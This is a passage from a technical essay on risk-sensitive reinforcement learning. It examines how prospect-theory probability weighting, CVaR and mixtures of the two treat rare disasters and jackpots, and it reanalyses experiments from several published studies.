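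$$\int_0^1 q_{g(\tau)}\,d\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 q_{\tau}\,dg(\tau).$$

The second is the distortion risk measure from the section on CVaR, with its sign reversed, and it gives a worst outcome of probability p the weight g(p). The agent uses the first. Substituting s = g(τ) turns the first formula into

$$\int_0^1 q_s\,dg^{-1}(s),$$

so it matches the second only if g is its own inverse. The only increasing function on this interval with that property is g(τ) = τ, which leaves the mean unchanged.

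CVaR is computed correctly because the researchers supplied an inverse, though they didn't call it one. For CVaR at level 0.1, the second formula uses the function min(τ/0.1, 1), and they supplied 0.1τ, the inverse of its rising part. For CPW, they supplied the curve itself, although the sampling method required its inverse. Their account of the functions also mixes the two conventions. They write that concave functions make an agent risk averse, which fits the second formula, but their function for risk-seeking agents is also concave, which fits the first.

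| True probability | Worst outcome, CPW as a weight | Worst outcome, CPW in the sampling | Best outcome, CPW as a weight | Best outcome, CPW in the sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.6% | 4.5% | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 0.16% | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.73% | 0.006% | 1.0% | 0.004% |

The reversal changes which route an agent chooses. The three delivery routes from the first section all have a mean of 10. When only the curve is applied, using it as a weight gives the jackpot route a score of 13.9, the steady route 10 and the crash route 7.4. Using it in the sampling gives the crash route 10.8, the steady route 10 and the jackpot route 9.1. An agent that uses the curve in its sampling therefore chooses the crash route, because the crash barely counts in the score.

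The agent also draws so few samples that it often misses the rare outcome. With 32 uniform draws, it samples at least one outcome from the worst 1% in about 28% of its evaluations of an action. Drawing through the weighting curve lowers this to about 5%, while using the curve's inverse would raise it to about 70%.

Dabney and colleagues plot the resulting distributions and say that CPW and one other function "reduce the impact of the tails of the distribution". A reader who knows only that the agent uses the curve from cumulative prospect theory would expect CPW to increase the tails' impact.

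### What the Atari scores can show

Dabney and colleagues compared the distortions on six games by average score. The CPW agent performed almost identically to the risk-neutral agent, which uses no distortion. An agent using CVaR at level 0.1 did much better on Asterix and Assault but somewhat worse on Qbert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did clearly worse than the risk-neutral agent on three of the six games. The researchers suggest that cautious agents may stay alive longer, which earns more points in many games, but they leave the question open.

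The CPW agent underweighted rare outcomes, so its near-neutral result provides no evidence about overweighting them. The result is weak evidence about underweighting too, because shrinking or enlarging both tails hardly moves the average when a game's returns are spread fairly evenly around it. The games also had no planted disaster whose frequency the researchers could count. The agent applied its curve at every decision to the discounted reward still to come, with no reference point and no loss aversion, so even with the inverse of that curve it would have tested only one part of CPT.

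Later researchers have kept the CPW name. Shen and colleagues' definition, for example, applies the function to cumulative probabilities, which makes the tails heavier, but a program that passes sampled levels through the same function would make them lighter. A designer therefore can't tell from the name how such an agent treats a rare disaster, but can find out by drawing many levels and counting how many fall below 0.01 after the transformation. With a parameter of 0.71, the share should be about 3.6%. A share of about 0.16% means that the transformation is reversed and makes the tails lighter.

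### Traffic lights and a million-point cell

Prashanth and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic lights, a scenario Markowitz and colleagues call "relatively simple". Prashanth's group trained one controller on average delay, one on the CPT utility of delays with true probabilities, and one on the full CPT value. Unlike the pedestrian study, this experiment isolates the effect of probability weighting, because the last two controllers differ only in that. The three controllers learned different policies. The full CPT controller achieved the highest CPT value, followed by the utility-only controller.

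However, the full CPT controller was trained to maximize that score. Its lead shows that the training worked and that including the curve made some difference to the policy. It doesn't show that drivers suffered fewer extreme delays. The task also didn't include a rare accident, so the result doesn't show whether the weighting would have prevented one.

Lepel and Barakat use a small grid world to illustrate the weighting curve. One cell has a 1% chance of paying a million points and otherwise costs 1,000. Each ordinary step costs 10 points, and reaching the goal earns 50,000. Entering the cell once adds about 9,000 points on average, and one of the shortest paths to the goal runs through it. An agent that maximizes the mean would therefore enter it too, so the CPT agent's attraction to the cell doesn't show that it accepts bets that lose points on average.

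The CPT agent would enter even without probability weighting. Lepel and Barakat used a utility exponent of 0.6, a loss aversion of 3, a reference point of 1, and a piecewise-linear weighting curve that multiplies the smallest probabilities by 4. An agent that reaches the goal ends with a gain whether or not it wins the million, so loss aversion has no effect.

| How the agent scores the path | Around the cell | Through the cell |
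|---|---|---|
| Same utility, true probabilities | 659 | 686 |
| Same utility, 1% chance weighted at 4% | 659 | 789 |

The curve makes the cell more attractive, but the agent would go through it anyway.

The comparison agent differed in its utility function as well as its weighting. Its utility was exponential and contained the term exp(−0.1x), where x is the return. At a return of 50,000 this term is e^(−5,000), which a computer would ordinarily round to zero. Unless the researchers rescaled the returns first, the agent's utility for a million points was the same as for 50,000, so it gained nothing by seeking the jackpot. The utility function alone could explain the difference in behavior.

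Lepel and Barakat's other simulations mostly test the formula or the algorithm. In the Bitcoin simulation described earlier, they also varied the exponent of the utility function and, for a different utility function, the degree of risk aversion. Scores were higher with lower exponents, but changing the exponent changes the scale of the score, so this doesn't show that the agent traded better. They also trained agents on grids from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and their gradient method handled larger grids better than the earlier method of Prashanth and colleagues. That comparison measured how fast an agent learns a CPT objective and didn't test how safely it behaves afterwards.

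### Counting catastrophes in 2026

In a more recent study of CVaR, *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted catastrophes directly. They studied Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program simulates many possible futures before choosing an action. The usual versions store an average return for each action. Their two planners, CATSO and PATSO, store a distribution of returns and favor actions with a high CVaR. CATSO sorts the simulated returns into bins, while PATSO keeps individual values and merges the closest ones when it runs out of room. Both planners have a simulator of the task, so unlike the other agents in this section, they don't train a policy beforehand.

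The table compares them with UCT, a standard planner that maximizes the mean. For each task, the researchers repeated the search with 50 random seeds and evaluated each result on 200 simulated episodes.

| Task | What counts as a catastrophe | CVaR level | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | Losing 10 points | 0.25 | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous vehicle | Highest cost on a high-risk road | 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
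| Risky shortcut | Falling off a cliff | 0.05 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting game | Bankruptcy | 0.25 | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | Severe penalty from a guard | 0.25 | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

*Average number of catastrophes per 200 episodes.*

The CVaR planners had fewer catastrophes in nine of the ten comparisons, and often had none. The exception was CATSO in the vehicle task, where it did no better than UCT. Both planners still went bankrupt in the betting game, although they could always bet nothing.

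But most of these catastrophes aren't rare. In the treasure game, a planner can take a guaranteed 2 points or try for a treasure that pays 500 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10. Trying is worth 194 points on average. The CVaR planners take the 2 points because the worst quarter of attempts all lose 10. This gives them a perfect score on the catastrophe count, but many designers would prefer a planner that tries for the treasure, even though it fails 60% of the time. In the vehicle task, Trinh and colleagues describe the highway's extreme cost as rare, but the probabilities they list give it a 40% chance on each stretch of road.

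The risky shortcut most closely resembles a rare disaster. Wind in certain cells has a 2% chance of pushing the agent towards the cliff. UCT fell in about 4% of episodes, roughly what crossing two such cells would produce, and the CVaR planners never fell. The planners apply CVaR at every step, which at level 0.05 makes a 2% risk count as 40%. The Tversky-Kahneman curve for losses makes it count as 6.2%. The experiment shows that a very heavy weight kept the planners away from the cliff, but not whether the much lighter CPT weight would have.

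The researchers tuned the CVaR level for each task, choosing among 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. They also tuned the standard planners' settings, so the comparison isn't one-sided. But as the earlier examples showed, a level that suits one disaster can hide another, and someone who deploys an agent usually can't test several levels against the disaster beforehand.

Each of the 2026 tasks offers a reasonably safe option, such as a longer route around the guard, and a planner can improve its worst outcomes by taking it. The pedestrian robot's CVaR agent, which failed, had no comparable route through the crowd, and its rewards made an early collision better than a long, fruitless run. Whether CVaR makes an agent useful as well as cautious seems to depend on having such an option.

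### An experiment that would isolate the curve

None of these experiments varied only the weighting in an environment with both a rare disaster and a rare jackpot. Two controllers in the traffic study differed only in their weighting, but the study wasn't designed to include either outcome. The guarded maze has both large losses and large gains, since the guard's payouts run from −60 to +60, but UCT met a severe penalty in 31% of episodes, so the bad outcome wasn't rare. No agent in the maze study used a CPT curve.

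A one-step test of the kind suggested earlier could fill the gap. An agent with a reference point of zero chooses once between doing nothing and accepting a gamble. One agent uses the full 1992 CPT estimates, and a second uses the same utility function with true probabilities. Three gambles would be enough to distinguish the two agents from each other and from agents that maximize the mean or CVaR.

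| Gamble | Mean | CPT utility, true probabilities | Full CPT | CVaR at level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, but lose 40 with probability 1% | accepts | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| Lose 1, but gain 80 with probability 1% | refuses | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| Lose 100 with probability 1%, gain 200 with probability 1%, otherwise nothing | accepts | refuses | accepts | refuses |

*Predicted choices, calculated from the formulas.*

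At a probability of 1%, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains about ten of each rare outcome, so the agents could learn the odds without special sampling methods. Researchers could then lower that probability to see when the estimation errors described earlier begin to change the choices. The third gamble, which carries a 1% chance of losing 100, is the most relevant to safety. The agent without the weighting curve turns it down. Adding the curve should make the agent accept it, even though the same curve made it refuse the first gamble.

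## Using different curves for losses and gains

In the last of the three proposed test gambles, the agent takes a 1% risk of losing 100 because the gain curve exaggerates the 1% chance of winning 200. A designer can leave that exaggeration out, because CPT doesn't require a distorted curve for both losses and gains. If w⁻ remains the Tversky-Kahneman curve and w⁺ becomes a straight line, w⁺(p) = p, an agent with the rest of the 1992 estimates refuses all three gambles.

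### What a single function ties together

Lepel and Barakat present separate curves for losses and gains as an advantage of CPT over distortion risk measures, where one function g fixes both w⁻ and w⁺. They write that such measures can't capture "extreme pessimism about rare losses and mild optimism about rare gains". That seems too strong, because the weight of a rare loss depends on g near zero and the weight of a rare gain depends on g near one, so a designer can shape the two ends independently. For example, if g rises to 0.04 at a probability of 1%, then linearly to 0.985 at 99%, and then to 1, a 1% disaster is weighted at four times its probability and a 1% jackpot at only 1.5 times.

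A single g ties the treatment of rare gains to that of likely losses, because both depend on its upper end. An inverse-S g always overweights rare jackpots as well as rare disasters. A designer who wants to keep the whole inverse-S curve for losses and leave gains undistorted needs two functions. One function is enough to combine caution about disasters with indifference to jackpots, as CVaR does.

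### Straightening the gain curve, or raising λ

The table shows the earlier gambles recalculated. One column uses a straight gain curve, with λ still at 2.25. Another uses both 1992 curves, with λ raised to 10.

| | Mean | 1992 estimates | λ = 10 | Straight gain curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 1% jackpot that justifies risking 1 point | 99 | 63 | 345 | 442 |
| Smallest one-in-a-million jackpot that justifies risking 1 point | 999,999 | 36,000 | 198,000 | 16.5 million |
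| Equally likely tails of 1%: smallest jackpot, as a multiple of the disaster | 1 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 12 |
| Equally likely tails of one in a million: the same | 1 | 0.72 | 3.9 | 326 |
| Smallest one-in-a-million jackpot that justifies a 1% risk of losing 100 | 1 million | 93,000 | 505,000 | 42 million |
| Largest loss risked at 1% for a likely gain of 1 | 99 | 14 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Smallest gain that justifies risking 1 point on a coin toss | 1 | 2.7 | 15 | 2.3 |

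With a straight gain curve, the agent rejects losing tickets and equal stakes at all of these probabilities. It is almost exactly as cautious about a lone disaster as before, and at one in a million it still risks a loss of about 20,000 times the gain. The St. Petersburg game is again worth about 16 ducats instead of an infinite amount. The agent also rejects the casino plan of stopping after the first lost toss, however many rounds the casino allows. The possible gains add at most 0.5 to the plan's score, while the even chance of losing a point subtracts 1.02.

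Raising λ works much less well, because it makes the agent more cautious about everyday losses without stopping it from gambling on rare jackpots. At λ = 10, the agent refuses a coin toss that risks 1 point unless it can win 15, and it refuses equal stakes until each tail is rarer than about 1 in 3 trillion. But it accepts lottery tickets with negative expected value once the jackpot is rarer than about 1 in 5,000, and it still accepts a 1% risk of losing 100 for a jackpot whose expected value is half that of the loss. For any fixed λ, the agent will accept a losing ticket if the jackpot is rare enough, because with the 1992 estimates a jackpot counts for more as it becomes rarer and proportionally larger.

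With the straight curve, loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity still apply, so the agent turns down a one-in-a-million prize unless it is more than 16 times the fair amount. This objective would be a poor fit for an agent searching for new drugs, where most attempts fail and a rare success pays for them.

### What the change leaves in place

The new agent still gambles when a loss is likely, since only w⁻ and the utility function affect that choice. It will accept a certain loss of at most 88 points to avoid a 97% chance of losing 100. If it re-plans after losing a coin toss, it still bets again to get back to its fixed reference point.

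The reference point matters even more when the gain curve is straight. If it lies far below every return, the agent treats all outcomes as gains and uses their true probabilities. It will then accept a 1% chance of losing up to 99 times the likely gain, as would an agent that maximizes the mean. The limit was 10 times with the 1992 curves for both gains and losses, so straightening the gain curve removes that protection.

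Using a straight line for gains makes the gain part of the score easier to estimate, but the loss part remains as hard to estimate as before. The gain part becomes an ordinary average of utilities, which is unbiased at any batch size, and the straight line meets Lepel and Barakat's smoothness condition without flattening.

A designer can fix the first two problems by moving the curves further from their 1992 shapes. With w⁻(p) = p^0.69, the agent accepts a sure loss of up to 97.6 to avoid the 97% chance of losing 100, and it stops after a lost toss. With w⁺(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^0.69, a 1% disaster gets a weight of 4.2% even when it counts as a small gain, and rare jackpots get less weight than their probability. But both functions come from the single concave g discussed in the section on CVaR, so a designer who removes every kind of gambling that the curves cause no longer needs separate curves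 for losses and gains.

### Mean return plus CVaR

A simpler objective is the weighted sum of mean return and CVaR from the section on CVaR:

$$(1-k)\,\mathbb{E}[X] + k\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X).$$

With k = 0.2 and α = 0.05, a disaster that falls entirely within the worst 5% of outcomes gets a weight of 0.8 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 times its probability, and a rare, large gain gets 0.8 times its probability.

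| | Straight gain curve | 80% mean, 20% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest 1% jackpot that justifies risking 1 point | 442 | 124 |
| Smallest one-in-a-million jackpot that justifies risking 1 point | 16.5 million | 1.25 million |
| Equally likely tails of 1%: smallest jackpot, as a multiple of the disaster | 12 | 6 |
| Smallest one-in-a-million jackpot that justifies a 1% risk of losing 100 | 42 million | 6 million |
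| Largest loss risked at 1% for a likely gain of 1 | 15 | 20 |
| Largest loss risked at one in a million for a likely gain of 1 | 20,000 | 208,000 |
| Most it would pay to escape a 97% chance of losing 100 | 88 | 97.6 |

The mixture removes the gambling, including gambling to avoid likely losses, and the agent needs much less extra reward to accept a good long shot. Like CVaR alone, the mixture needs no reference point.

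The mixture protects less against the rarest disasters, because the factor of 4.8 doesn't grow as they become rarer. Like CVaR, it also ignores how losses are distributed within the tail. It scores policy A from the section on CVaR at −2.4 and policy B, which can lose 4,000, at −2.2, so it picks policy B. The agent with the straight gain curve picks policy A. As before, a small weight on CVaR at level 0.01% would reverse the mixture's choice.

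### Rats that avoid the worst outcome

An experiment with 20 rats offers some evidence that animals treat rare, extreme gains differently from rare, extreme losses. The rats chose repeatedly among four holes that delivered either sugar pellets or a time-out, during which they couldn't earn food. One hole could produce a jackpot of 80 pellets, another a time-out of 240 seconds, a third either extreme, and the fourth neither. Each extreme occurred in fewer than 1% of choices.

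The holes with a jackpot otherwise gave slightly fewer pellets, an average of 2.9 instead of 3.1. The holes without the long time-out had slightly longer ordinary time-outs, an average of 9.3 seconds instead of 8.7. The researchers set every time-out at three seconds for each pellet in the matching schedule of gains, so seeking jackpots and avoiding long time-outs required proportionally equal sacrifices in ordinary outcomes.

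Over 41 sessions, 13 rats almost completely avoided the long time-out while choosing the jackpot holes only part of the time. Another five did not show this asymmetry. After a long time-out, the rats became slightly more averse to it over their next ten choices, while a jackpot had no clear effect.

The researchers then fitted learning models to the choices. A standard model keeps a running average of each hole's gains and losses. Their extended model can also add one fixed term to any hole that may produce a jackpot and another to any hole that may produce the long time-out. A version with at least one of these terms fitted best for 17 rats. The term for the long time-out was typically negative among the 13 avoiders.

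The design could have produced much of this pattern. Before the test, the researchers assigned the hole with a jackpot and no long time-out to each rat's favourite position, and the hole with neither extreme to its second favourite. A rat that alternated between these positions would avoid every long time-out and get some jackpots. The researchers argue that the rats varied their choices too much for position to be the main cause, but the 13 avoiders mostly moved between these two holes. The reaction to a long time-out is harder to explain by habit, though it was small. The model's extra terms also don't depend on how likely the extreme outcome is, so the study can't be used to estimate a weighting curve.

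### Where the curves could come from

Lepel and Barakat assume that designers already know the curves from experts, surveys or behavioural studies. They cite a survey across 53 countries in which CPT estimates varied with culture and economic conditions, so a designer who wants to use a human curve has to choose which population's curve to use. They suggest that an agent could learn the curves from data, but warn that this may reinforce undesirable biases.

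*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* tests the learning step with simulated users who compare robot movements through a crowd. When these users followed CPT, a program that assumed they did so chose better actions for them than a simpler program that assumed they followed expected utility. The simpler program did better when the users did follow expected utility.

The study had no human participants, so it provides no new human curve. The researchers put the 1992 parameters into Prelec's formula, where the same values produce a different curve. A curvature of 0.69 gives a loss with a 2% probability a weight of 7.7% in Prelec's formula, compared with 6.2% on the Tversky-Kahneman curve. They also simulated each movement only 50 times, so no outcome could have an estimated probability between zero and 2%.

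Designers could instead ask people directly. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a short list of candidate distortion functions and give each the same probability. A person then repeatedly chooses between two portfolios. The program usually picks the pair of portfolios that best separates the two leading candidates, but sometimes it picks a pair to separate two random candidates. After each answer, it raises the probability of every candidate consistent with that choice. They prove that the right candidate's probability approaches 1 if it is on the list and the person's chance of choosing in line with it exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

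The proof allows for wrong answers, but its guarantee requires a very large number of questions. With five candidates, random pairs in 10% of rounds and a person who answers correctly 80% of the time, the bound guarantees nothing at 95% confidence until about 8 million questions have been asked. The method may need far fewer in practice. Rare disasters pose a bigger obstacle, because a question's power to separate two candidates is limited by the square of the largest gap between their curves. Curves that differ only at probabilities below 1 in 1,000 have a small gap, so distinguishing them takes very large stakes or very many answers. The sample question that Liu and colleagues print lists losses in steps of 10 percentage points, so a designer would learn little from it about a 1% crash.

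*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scores an action as a weighted average of its return quantiles, which includes the mean, CVaR and mixtures of the two as special cases. During training, the program draws the weights at random, rather than asking people for them, and gradually makes them more equal. At deployment it uses, for each action, the least favourable weights within a set distance of equal ones. This shifts weight from good outcomes to bad ones, so it doesn't make the agent favour rare, large gains.

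Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated boat among obstacles and hidden currents. In the hardest setting, it reached its goal in 86.7% of runs with the least favourable weights, 82.7% with equal weights and 8.7% with CVaR at level 0.25, which scores only the worst quarter of outcomes. The difference between the first two is within the variation between test sets. Most of the CVaR runs ended in a collision or outside the boundary, so CVaR didn't make the boat safe. They didn't test a mixture of mean and CVaR, but their results fit the idea that a cautious objective should take most of the distribution into account.

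This method also offers little protection against very rare disasters. The deployed agent uses 64 quantiles, the lowest at 0.8%, so a disaster rarer than about 1 in 128 may not appear in any of them. If a disaster fills the lowest quantile and all other returns are equal, the distance permitted in the boat task lets the disaster's weight rise to about 1.9 times its usual value, well below the factor of 4 that the 1992 loss curve gives a 1% loss.

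### Whether a safety curve has to be human

One could object that a designer who straightens one curve and reshapes the other has given up the main reason for using CPT, which was to judge outcomes as people do. On this view, a curve designed to avoid crashes is just another hand-tuned penalty described in psychological terms.

Using different curves for losses and gains does make an agent's choices less like people's, as the objection says, but the agent's safety doesn't depend on that resemblance. Many people ignore the rare disasters that a designer most wants an agent to avoid. An agent that closely matched human choices would probably also buy lottery tickets, and the match wouldn't justify letting it do so.

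A designer who gives up the human fit must justify each part of the objective on other grounds. There is then no special reason to use an exponent of 0.88, a λ of 2.25, or a reference point picked for convenience in a safety objective. Mean plus CVaR becomes a serious alternative because it has only two parameters, both easy to interpret. The case for separate CPT curves is strongest where a real reference point exists, such as a patient's usual level of pain, and where the designer has measured the attitudes of the person who bears the losses. A designer can't infer the risk a pedestrian would accept from a delivery company's taste for long shots.
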